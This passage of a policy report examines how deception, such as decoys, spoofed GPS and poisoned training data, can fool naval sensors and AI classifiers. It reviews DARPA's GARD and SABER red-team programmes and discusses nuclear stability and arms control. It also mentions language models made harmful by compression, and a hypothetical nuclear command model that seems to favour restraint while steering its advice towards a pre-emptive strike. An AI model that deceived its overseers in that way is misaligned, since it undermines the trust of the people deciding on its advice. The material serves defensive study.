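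The staff also has to consider whether an ordinary fault is the cause. Stech and Elsässer expect a broken sensor or an unreliable informant to produce scattered anomalies, whereas a planned deception should produce consistent ones across several sensors and days. Jones also advised checking how much the data vary, because false data can have a normal average but too little variation. The track of the tanker Kapitan Schemilkin, for example, was suspiciously smooth.

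If the berths are full and the drone finds no minesweepers, decoys are the most likely explanation. The staff should then ask what the decoys are meant to distract from, and search other approaches to the coast. It should also keep one sensor on the group, since Soviet planners intended to make real strikes look like obvious decoys.

### How much evidence each action needs

The staff doesn't have to settle on one explanation before doing anything. It can act on weak evidence if a mistake would be cheap. A simple rule compares the harm an action does if the contact is not a threat with the harm it prevents if the contact is one:

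threshold = harm if wrong / (harm if wrong + harm prevented if right)

The table uses invented units in which losing a warship counts as 100. Sending a drone or a warning prevents only part of that loss, because the opponent can still attack.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Harm prevented if right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch with sensors already in use | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Send a drone to look | 1 | 49 | 2% |
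| Warn by radio, which reveals the defender's position | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Fire | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The figure of 900 allows for the contacts being crewed merchant ships. If the drone rules that out, only warships and empty decoys remain, and a mistaken strike would waste missiles but kill no one. If the wasted missiles count as 25, the threshold for firing falls to 20%. Ruling out merchant ships can therefore affect the decision more than further evidence that the contacts are warships.

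This rule is a recommendation of this report, based on ordinary decision theory. The numbers are based on the assumption that a war is already under way. Law or orders may forbid an action that the rule would allow.

### How long the checks can take

Every check uses up time that the defender may need for its response:

time for checks = time until the threat arrives − time needed to respond

Suppose the group's missiles have a range of 100 nautical miles. At 15 knots, the ships need 5 hours 20 minutes to come within range. If the defender needs an hour to prepare, it has 4 hours 20 minutes for checks. Re-examining the raw radar data takes ten minutes, a drone flying at 120 knots reaches the group after 80 minutes, and a new satellite picture takes four hours to order and receive. These checks would take five and a half hours if done one after another, which is too long, but only four hours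 if the defender starts them all at once.

If the group first appears at 90 miles, it can fire immediately, and a missile travelling at 540 knots would arrive in ten minutes. The crew then has time only for checks aboard its own ship. If the first sign of danger is a missile coming over the horizon 18 miles away, the crew has two minutes.

In that case the crew has to rely on rules it learned beforehand. It can shoot at the missile without deciding whether the distant group is real, so self-defence requires different evidence from attacking the group. But even self-defence can go wrong when identification fails, as when USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter.

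### DARPA's tests of military AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to develop defences against false inputs, and published many of the resulting tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, software for repeating attacks against different defences, and APRICOT, a set of images for studying physical patches. It also lists defences with known flaws that researchers can use to practise finding faults. This practice is useful because, as DARPA (2021) reported, developers often expect a defence to stop a range of attacks, then find that a minor variation defeats it.

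GARD was due to end in fiscal 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA gave some of the program's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, where staff can adapt them to military systems. The article gives no measure of how well the tools protect a system in service.

A later programme, SABER, uses a red team (a group that plays the enemy) to attack AI systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers have usually tested attacks in conditions much more controlled than a battlefield, so the operational risks "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan. The red team will start with uncrewed ground vehicles and then repeat the exercises with drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD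 Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model, even though an opponent can also attack the surroundings, sensors, data and communication links.

The planned tests address several gaps in the academic experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each exercise will last at least seven days. The red team will have to deal with several sensors at once, and its access to information about the target will range from full to almost none. DARPA will also examine how hard the attacks are to notice and how they affect the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle.

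But SABER doesn't test ships, so it won't show how waves or sea clutter affect an attack. It also excludes language models, including the kind that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. DARPA wants the red team to find weaknesses, not develop defences, though the team will share what it learns with the defenders.

The programme's aims, rules and some contracts are public. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 that includes field tests. But the exercises require a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything the participants publish. A navy outside the programme may therefore learn little about which attacks worked.

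### What the standards agency can offer

The US standards agency's guide to attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is entirely public. It defines types of attack and describes the limits of known defences, but sets no pass mark for a military system. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues note that researchers test defences under such different assumptions that their results are often impossible to compare. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it.

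Detecting adversarial examples is, in general, as hard as building a classifier that resists them, according to one proof. An alarm that detects attacks on a model would therefore be no easier to make reliable than the model itself. Testing can still make an attack require more resources than some opponents have.

Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely so that it can run on a small computer, but this can make the model easier to fool. Researchers have shown that compression can turn an apparently harmless language model into a harmful one. A navy should therefore test the exact version installed aboard its ships, as well as the larger original in the laboratory.

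### Exercises with false and missing signals

The most open tests of spoofed navigation take place each September around Bleik, a village in northern Norway. Norwegian authorities transmit jamming and counterfeit satellite signals for a week, and participants bring their own receivers. ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* reports that 360 people from 120 organisations attended in 2025. The tests have included equipment aboard ships, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic*.

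Some of the false signals line up closely with the real ones, so a receiver registers only a slight shift. Others suddenly present a different set of satellites, which is easier to detect. The organisers publish the planned transmissions and a log of what they actually sent (*Jammertest*, 2026). A manufacturer can fix a fault and return the next year to test the repair against the same signal.

The organisers don't collect reports of participants' failures, so nobody can calculate how many receivers passed. However, RNT Foundation's *First Results* (2022) describes receivers that could use other satellite systems but gave GPS so much weight that they followed counterfeit GPS signals. Buyers therefore can't assume that a receiver able to use four systems will compare them.

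Naval exercises are less informative to outsiders. In March 2026, Spanish, German and French warships practised emission control and electronic defence in the North Sea, according to the Spanish Defence Staff's *Naval units from Spain, Germany and France conduct the 'Dynamic Guard'* (2026). SeaWaves adds that the frigates alternated between silence and active transmission. The accounts call the exercise a success but don't include how often crews misidentified a contact or how long they took to notice false data.

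In a sea trial that July, US forces tested an emitter meant to counter disruption of GPS. The Army said crews could deploy, control and recover it, according to Inside GNSS's *Army, Navy and Space Force Test Maritime “Hammer of the Gods”*, but this doesn't establish how well it countered the disruption. The same month, experts from NATO's communications agency, NCIA, collected data with an interference detector aboard a Finnish patrol vessel.

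The US Navy has also commissioned a study of how its forces could keep operating when an enemy denies or degrades their data. The National Academies completed it in 2022. The study's question is public, but the report is classified.

### Working without satellite navigation or AI

On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported by radio that they had lost GPS. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe what looked like spoofing, with position jumps on at least seven ships. The port's traffic controllers could collect reports by voice radio, which didn't depend on GPS, and the seven reports together pointed to an outside cause. Inside GNSS connects the episode with an official GPS test that appeared on the Coast Guard's public schedule only two weeks later. With an accurate notice, crews would have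 known when to rely on other instruments.

Crews who have practised can already navigate without GPS, using landmarks, radar and depth. According to SpaceWar, navigating without GPS is still far in the future for today's ships, which may be true of automatic replacements based on magnetism or motion sensors. *Modern Navigation Challenges Case Study Based on Students’ Practices*, by Kerbrat and Pietraszkiewicz, describes students learning to navigate aboard a training ship in the Gulf of Gdańsk. A useful drill would disconnect GPS from every instrument that depends on it, not only the position display.

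By analogy with navigation drills, operators should also practise identifying contacts from the raw sensor data with the classifier's labels hidden. This would also show how much work the software normally does. If a ship tracks 40 contacts and each takes two minutes to identify, one operator needs 80 minutes to label them all. The fallback plan therefore has to specify which contacts to identify first, such as the nearest ones that are still approaching.

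If a few strange images are enough to make a crew switch off its AI classifier, an opponent can slow the ship down without fooling the classifier. The crew could instead stop using the classifier's labels for the affected sensor and keep the tracker running. It also needs a rule for when to use the labels again, such as after the classifier passes a test against known contacts.

### Unused sensor modes and retraining

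A navy can keep some of a radar's pulse patterns or a sonar's frequencies unused until war. US forces call these wartime reserve modes. An opponent's decoy tuned to the radar's peacetime pulse patterns may then give the wrong echo. The advantage shrinks after first use, because the opponent can record the new signal and rebuild the decoy.

An AI system's training data come mostly from peacetime, when reserve modes are kept unused. A classifier that has never seen data from a reserve mode may misidentify both real ships and decoys. The navy would have to collect examples in simulators or on ranges that the opponent can't observe, and test the classifier on them before a war. Crews also need to practice with the mode in these settings.

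Once a navy discovers a deception, it can add the confirmed false examples to the training data, but it should first save the original recordings and the old model so that it can undo the change. It should then test the new model on real ships as well as on the decoy, because a model that rejects every contact resembling the decoy would pass a decoy-only test but might also reject a real warship. GARD's experience suggests that the test should also include slightly altered decoys.

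An opponent who expects the navy to retrain its model after an incident could also stage one to supply misleading examples, perhaps by letting the navy "discover" a decoy that closely resembles one of the opponent's real ships. In its SABER program, DARPA plans to test data pipelines that a red team has poisoned, but it doesn't guarantee that the defending team will retrain on the corrupted data in every exercise. The results aren't public yet. Holding new examples out of training until someone has checked them by other means is a sensible precaution, but no one has published a measure of its benefit.

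### When crews stop believing true reports

Training people to expect deception can make them reject the truth, as the Belgian authorities did when they dismissed Germany's real invasion plans as planted. Suppose a fleet receives 1,000 true reports and 10 false ones, and a check flags 5% of the true reports and 80% of the false ones, or 50 true reports and eight false ones. An officer who ignores every flagged report avoids eight deceptions but loses 50 true reports.

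Warnings would be more useful if they included the reason for doubt and the check that could resolve it. "Position disagrees with radar" gives the officer something to check, while "possible deception" mostly invites distrust. The system should also remove the warning once a check clears the report, and show the crew how earlier warnings turned out. These are recommendations, and the driver experiments on false alarms don't test whether better explanations would restore trust at sea.

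Exercises can create the same distrust. If half the contacts in every drill are fake, crews may learn to doubt half of what they see, though nearly all contacts on an ordinary patrol are genuine. Stech and Elsässer argue that people judge rare events badly because most of their experience is of common ones, and drills full of deception could make crews expect it too often instead of too rarely. Instructors could include long uneventful watches and true reports that look strange, and mark crews down for rejecting a real ship as well as for accepting a fake one.

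## Whether deception makes war more or less likely

A crew that stops believing true reports may lose its ship. Between states with nuclear weapons, the same doubt could prevent a war or start one, and strategists disagree about which is more likely.

Their dispute is about strategic stability, a condition in which no side has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Between nuclear powers, stability depends mostly on the ability to launch a second strike. A country has little reason to attack if enough of its opponent's weapons would survive to devastate it in return. An opponent can locate every missile silo, so nuclear powers also put missiles on submarines, and China and Russia put some on trucks that can leave their garrisons and hide.

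### The fear that AI will expose hidden weapons

Lieber and Press (2017) argued that computers were already eroding both of the ways in which countries protect their nuclear weapons, by making missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened silos and by improving the remote sensing that finds concealed weapons. AI could erode concealment faster by combining data from many sensors. Lin (2025), in a review of Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, quotes several such warnings. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator, fears that even submarines and mobile missiles may become vulnerable.

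*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a country with a large lead in AI might do this by the mid-2030s. Under some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. In clear weather, satellites carrying lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because the satellites would see it only now and then. The radar satellites would also find mobile launchers.

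Pimpale argues that cost prevents this today, and expects AI to lower it by automating engineering. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so building interceptors is a losing strategy. It would become a winning one if an interceptor cost only $100,000. That would take a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale elsewhere expects AI to cut costs tenfold, which would only make the two prices equal.

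*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists obstacles that AI alone doesn't remove. A launcher may move in the time it takes to send its location to a weapon and for the weapon to fly there. The attacker would have to overcome this problem for every launcher in a large country at the same moment. Small underwater drones carry little power and can't easily send messages through sea water, so a drone following a submarine would struggle to report its position.

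### Geist's reply

Geist, a researcher at RAND, adds that the hunted country will use AI too. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) predicted "fog of war machines", automated planners that combine decoys, false radio traffic and deliberately placed real equipment until an opponent can't make sense of its sensor data. They also suggested adding signs of fakery to genuine radio traffic, so that the opponent never gets a clean example from which to learn to tell real traffic from fake.

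The hider has better information than the searcher. A country hiding its launchers can record them from every angle and test decoys against its own search software, while the searcher has to learn from whatever the hider lets it see.

According to Lin, Geist gives two reasons why more sensors won't solve the searcher's problem. First, some of the data will be wrong because of deception, faulty instruments or incompetent people. The searcher needs a theory of which data to disregard, and more data can't fully supply it because the new data may be wrong too. Second, the computing work needed to combine the data can grow faster than the searcher can add computers.

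Suppose satellites photograph an area three times, an hour apart, and each picture shows ten identical launchers. To follow every launcher, software has to match the sightings in each picture with those in the next:

ways to match = (10 × 9 × … × 1)² ≈ 13 trillion

Ten perfect decoys bring each picture to 20 contacts and raise the number of ways to match contacts between pictures to about 6 × 10³⁶. Real tracking software avoids most of this work by discarding impossible matches, such as one that would require a truck to have driven 300 km in an hour.

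Lin points out that the theory concerns the worst case. Many real scenes may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. This weakens the argument from computing, though a country that understands the software can try to create the worst case, such as by gathering launchers and decoys at a crossroads where every match is plausible. The argument from bad data seems stronger, because even a computer fast enough to check every match would still be working from pictures that the opponent had staged.

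Lin also finds it absurd to suppose that a country would do nothing as its forces became visible. When radar exposed bombers, their crews flew lower and dropped chaff. Pimpale suggests that a country behind in AI could build more weapons, sabotage its rival's AI or negotiate a treaty, but doesn't consider decoys. They may be one of the few responses such a country could still manage, since a convincing dummy truck takes much less engineering than a submarine.

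### Destroying all of ten launchers

An attacker who fears retaliation has to destroy nearly everything. If it has the same chance p of destroying each of n launchers, and each result is independent of the others:

chance of destroying all = pⁿ

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of ten launchers has a 60% chance of destroying them all. If deception lowers the chance per launcher to 80%, the chance of destroying all ten falls to 11%.

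| Chance per launcher | All 10 destroyed | At most 1 of 10 survives | All 100 destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 99.6% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% | 38% | Almost 0 |

The third column shows why missile defence matters to Pimpale's argument. If the attacker can shoot down everything a single surviving launcher fires, its chance of escaping retaliation rises from 60% to 91%. Few leaders would accept even the remaining 9% risk of losing several cities.

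Small forces get less protection. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, because launchers are in their garrisons, bombers are at their airfields, and only the positions of a few submarines at sea are unknown. An attacker with an 80% chance of destroying each of four submarines has a 41% chance of destroying them all. Geist's reply therefore depends on how well deception protects those submarines, or on whether defenders start deceiving in peacetime, for example by moving real and dummy launchers in and out of the garrisons.

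The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't make others more likely. Suppose instead that a single deception fools all the attacker's sensors 20% of the time, and that the attacker locates every launcher correctly the other 80%. The attacker then destroys all ten launchers 80% of the time, rather than 11%. The hider is therefore much better protected by using a different deception for each launcher than by using the same one for all ten.

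Decoys lower an attacker's chances only if the attacker can't hit every contact. An attacker with 50 warheads to spare can destroy 10 launchers and 40 decoys without knowing which are which. Extra warheads don't help against concealed launchers, however, unless the attacker bombards whole regions.

Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, not the true chance. An attacker that believes it has a 99% chance of destroying each of ten launchers expects to destroy all ten 90% of the time. If hidden deception has cut the real chance to 80% per launcher, the attack will probably fail, but by then it will have started a nuclear war. To deter an attack, a country has to make its opponent doubt its own information, which means letting it know that decoys and false signals are in use. Before attacking Pearl Harbor, by contrast, Japan needed the United States to be confident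 in its information.

The deceiving side has doubts as well. Geist and Blumenthal quote the strategist Paul Bracken, who observed that it is hard to prove a deception will work. A country that can't test its decoys against the real opponent may not feel safe enough to wait out a crisis.

### The hunt for Iran's launchers

The 2026 war with Iran was a rough test of this with conventional weapons. Estimates of how many launchers survived varied, but a later US assessment estimated that Iran had kept about 70% of its mobile launchers, according to The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. The US television station KQ2 reported that two sources had told CNN that Iran made its launchers hard to track by moving them after firing. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Philadelphia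 Inquirer that destroying the remaining missiles and mobile launchers had proved "maddeningly difficult".

Tunnels and repairs helped too, and nuclear warheads would destroy a launcher from much farther away. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* draws a more worrying lesson from 2025, when Israel's Operation Rising Lion significantly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with missiles and Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers. It argues that China's nuclear forces are more vulnerable to a disarming strike than one would expect from their size.

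The results of the two Iranian campaigns are consistent, because an attacker may be able to disrupt a mobile force for days without destroying it. Disruption can be enough to win a conventional exchange, but a nuclear attacker has to worry about every launcher that survives.

### Faking an attack

Software that helps a dummy truck pass for a missile launcher could also help someone forge the signs of a missile attack.

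In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided the warning was wrong and reported a malfunction. Oko used no machine learning, and nobody had spoofed it. Horowitz warns that an AI warning system would add weaknesses. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones, and an opponent or a third party might hack or spoof it.

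A future officer in Petrov's position might also be less willing to doubt the machine. Horowitz cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored instruments, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

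An alarm should worry an officer more when an attack was already likely. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days. An alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm raises it to about 1%. If the chance during a crisis is one in 1,000 per day, the same alarm raises it to about 91%.

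A forger would send a false alarm during a crisis, when officers are most likely to believe it. But officers who know that alarms may be forged should trust real ones less. If the chance of a false alarm on a day of crisis rises to one in 100, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack is only about 9%. A state may therefore launch too early if it overlooks forgery, or hesitate during a real missile attack if it allows for forgery.

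Other deceptions could start a fight without involving a warning system. Within hours of the first strikes on Iran in February 2026, AI-generated pictures of the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire were spreading online, according to *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The US Navy could contact its own ship, but the public and allied governments couldn't, and they might have pressed for revenge or withdrawal over an attack that never happened. A false identity can also shift blame to a third country, as the Chinese drone posing as a Belarusian cargo plane might have done if it had caused an incident. False claims can work through ordinary intelligence channels too, since a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo was enough to send American aircraft into the air.

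Deception can also hide preparations for an attack. In June 2025 Ukraine hid short-range attack drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases, most of which housed bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes bases as far away as the Amur region, on the Chinese border. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so even a surprise attack on nuclear forces doesn't have to lead to nuclear war. But in the next crisis, guards at a bomber base may treat parked trucks as the start of an attack.

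### Hiding a force, or corrupting a warning

Whether deception calms a crisis depends largely on what it targets. A state that fears an attack can compare the damage it would suffer in each case:

threshold = damage after striking first / damage if the opponent strikes first

Suppose a state would suffer no damage if neither side attacked. Striking first reduces its expected damage only if the chance of an enemy attack exceeds a threshold, which equals the damage from enemy retaliation divided by the damage from an enemy first strike. If an enemy first strike would do 100 units of damage and the enemy's weapons are well hidden, enough might survive to do 95 units in return, so the threshold is 95%. If sensors have exposed those weapons, the survivors might do only 30 units, lowering the threshold to 30%. Hiding weapons therefore keeps the opponent's threshold high, whereas a forged alarm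 makes the opponent think an attack is more likely without changing the threshold.

| Deception | What the opponent can no longer tell | Likely effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy launchers, or noise-makers that imitate a submarine | Where the retaliatory force is | Discourages a first strike |
| False missile tracks in a warning system | Whether an attack has begun | Early launch, or disbelief of a real attack |
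| Forged orders or reports in a command network | What its own forces are doing | Pressure to launch while orders still get through |
| False data fed to surveillance satellites | Where the force is, and perhaps whether an attack is coming | Depends on what else the satellites are for |

The last row is the hardest to judge because some systems serve more than one purpose. Horowitz notes that conventional and nuclear forces sometimes share command systems. A navy might plant false ship positions in a shared system just to protect its carriers. If the opponent discovered the intrusion, it would see someone interfering with its nuclear command during a war and couldn't tell how far they meant to go.

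Geist's own argument crosses this line, because it covers blinding an opponent as well as hiding from it. According to another review of the book, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he expects states to "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness". Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge the danger and expect a "more jittery world". Even a state that honestly tried to show its force was harmless might fail, because its opponent could suspect that the display was staged.

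*Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026) recounts that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear weapons prevented war partly because each side could make "easy calculations" of what the other could do to it. Deception makes those calculations harder when it concerns how many weapons exist or whether they work. An attacker doesn't need to know where a submarine is to know what its missiles would do, so deception about location doesn't affect the calculations.

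Hiding weapons may also reduce the pressure on states to automate their nuclear forces or launch them early. Horowitz argues that states confident in their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces, while vulnerable ones such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Pimpale similarly expects that the mere belief that AI will expose nuclear forces will shorten decision times and make countries rely more on launching at the first warning. Good decoys could therefore help if they reassure their owner, even when the opponent's sensors are worse than feared.

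### What officials and exercises suggest

The officials Defense One quoted in August 2026 worried more about a gradual loss of trust than about a forged missile attack. Admiral Bradley of Special Operations Command said doubt about what is true would weaken the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter or defend against an attack. A military counter-intelligence official said AI had made deception "scalable" and that every source would become increasingly suspect. A former State Department intelligence official said the government had given up important tools for detecting foreign influence and was "largely flying blind".

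According to the article's headline, Bradley thinks deception makes a large conflict more likely. The remarks quoted in the article support the narrower claim that deception weakens deterrence, and none of the officials estimates how likely a war is. Bradley also credited fast, shared intelligence with the rescue of an F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines in April. Such operations become harder if the people sharing the data stop trusting it.

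Kunertova's workshop and scenario study, which the Atlantic Council ran with NATO, looked more directly at escalation. One question was whether using military AI made an opponent more likely to use a nuclear weapon for its electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics. Kunertova concluded that it didn't, and that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties mattered instead. But AI's speed and opacity did leave more room for misperception.

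If that is right, a deception that makes a navy waste missiles on empty rafts is much less likely to escalate a conflict than one that makes it sink a ferry. But experts in a workshop know they are in an exercise and have time to think, so their answers are weak evidence of how a tired watch crew would respond to a forged alarm.

### Ruses and perfidy

Most military deception is legal. Corn, in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, calls it a well-established and legitimate method of warfare with generally narrow prohibitions. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as permitted ruses.

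The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, or obliges the enemy to protect them, while intending to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is perfidy, and so is killing an enemy while posing as a civilian. The rule also helps to limit wars, because if one side fakes a surrender or a distress call, the other has a reason to ignore the next real one.

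The rules on flags are looser at sea. Under the San Remo Manual, a restatement of naval law that experts completed in 1994, a warship may fly a false flag while it approaches or escapes, but not while it attacks. It may never pose as a hospital ship or as a passenger ship carrying civilians. Military aircraft may never pose as civilian or neutral ones. In a war, the Chinese drone's Belarusian registration code would break that last rule, but its known flights took place in peacetime, when these rules don't apply.

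The manual predates AIS, but by analogy a warship could broadcast a merchant ship's identity until it attacked, though never a hospital ship's. An explosive boat that stayed disguised as a pleasure craft until it hit its target would break the rule, because it would be attacking while posing as civilian.

It is less clear whether fooling a machine can be perfidy, because the protocol refers to an enemy's confidence, in the sense of trust, and a classifier cannot trust anyone. But if a navy programs its missiles to spare hospital ships, its officers rely on the software to recognise them. A warship that sends a hospital ship's identity code to get close enough to attack betrays that reliance, even if no officer reads the code.

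A painted pattern that makes software classify a vessel as a hospital ship but means nothing to a person is a harder case, because it doesn't imitate any protective sign. It could do just as much harm, since navies that learned the label was unreliable might set their software to ignore it, and real hospital ships would then lose protection. Treaties written before such software existed don't settle the question.

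### Civilians beside a false target

If a navy places a transmitter that imitates a missile launcher beside a fishing village, the enemy may bomb the village. Corn notes that the danger decoys pose to civilians is older than AI. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German forces away from the beaches.

The answer may depend on who controlled the weapon. Under the Oslo Manual, which Corn cites, a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" takes on responsibility according to how much control they have and for how long. If the navy had broken into the enemy's missile and steered it into the village, the navy would be responsible. If the navy only sends a false signal, the enemy still chooses the target and decides to fire. Corn thinks it would be much harder to argue that the navy controlled the missile in that case, and warns that treating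 the signal as control might excuse the enemy from its duty to check its target.

The deceiver may still bear some responsibility if the harm was foreseeable. It could often avoid that harm easily by putting the transmitter in an empty field. This would also make escalation less likely, if Kunertova is right that casualties affect it more than the technology that causes them.

### Keeping warning systems off limits

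States could agree not to enter, jam or feed false data into one another's nuclear warning and command systems, and there are precedents for this. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Later treaties banned interference with the satellites each side used to check compliance. One of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 (Kimball, 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

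No inspector could confirm that a state was keeping such a promise. An intruder collecting intelligence may use the same access as one preparing sabotage, and few states would give up spying. Each state would have to watch its own systems for violations. A state that found one might not want to publish the evidence, because doing so could reveal how it detects intruders. A third party could also have forged the traces.

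The promise could still restrain the states that made it, because their naval planners would know which networks to leave alone. That might prevent accidental overlap between carrier protection and nuclear command. But states would have to separate the two kinds of network, at least enough for an opponent to know where the boundary lies.

### Incident channels

Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement used notifications and shared information to prevent misunderstandings between ships, and Horowitz judges that it reduced the risk of conflict only mildly. The new agreement would encourage states to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that an accident wouldn't be mistaken for an attack.

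A claim that an incident was accidental is weak evidence, because a deceiver would make it too. It becomes more useful when the receiver can check part of it. If a drone boat rams a patrol vessel, the drone's owner could report the positions of its other drones and order them all to withdraw, and the other navy could confirm this with its own radar. That navy couldn't confirm whether a person or a program had been steering because, as Horowitz points out, autonomy can't be observed directly.

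The channel has to be hard to forge. The counter-intelligence official quoted by Defense One described cloned voices and faces that can fool people who know the real person. Codes exchanged in advance and regular test calls would help. A channel also needs time to work. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) warns that AI can make retaliation so fast that nobody can stop it, which makes a promise of restraint less believable.

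### Human decisions on nuclear use

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions or ways of holding one another to account. Lonergan reports that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means.

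A promise to keep a person in the launch decision doesn't stop deception, because that person can be deceived. A president with three minutes to approve a launch based on one AI summary would still meet the terms of the promise. An essay in Foreign Affairs goes further and argues that humans should also keep control of early warning while AI still has problems such as hallucination and spoofing. A more useful commitment might require at least one source of warning that no AI has processed, and enough time to consult it.

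Software is hard to verify because its owner can change it after inspectors leave and may not fully understand it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical nuclear command model that appears to favour restraint while steering its advice towards a pre-emptive strike. The example shows how a state could sincerely promise human control and still be unable to convince others that its system was safe.

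Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" to block AI actions that lead towards nuclear use, along with regular reports and independent audits. Auditors could check staffing, procedures and physical switches more reliably than code. For example, a launch circuit that stays open until a person turns a key is easier to inspect than a program meant to wait for approval. Horowitz expects the states least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be the least willing to sign an agreement, though they may also be the most tempted to automate.

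### Limits on sensors, and counting what is hidden

Pimpale suggests treaty limits on surveillance satellites, missile interceptors and the computing power used for military research. Satellites would be the easiest to verify, because other countries can count objects in orbit. But the country in the lead has little reason to accept a limit that mainly protects its rival.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a country could use guarantees built into AI hardware to assure other states that its AI work won't undermine their nuclear deterrents. This would require defining the forbidden work in terms that hardware can check, but software that tracks a haulage company's lorries may differ little from software that tracks missile launchers.

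Arms control also requires states to count one another's weapons, which seems to conflict with hiding them. The START I treaty of 1991 dealt with this by letting each side ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open for satellites to count. Inspectors on the ground could also examine declared launchers up close, where a dummy is much harder to pass off as real. Each side then knew roughly how many launchers the other had, but not where they were once they were allowed to disperse again.
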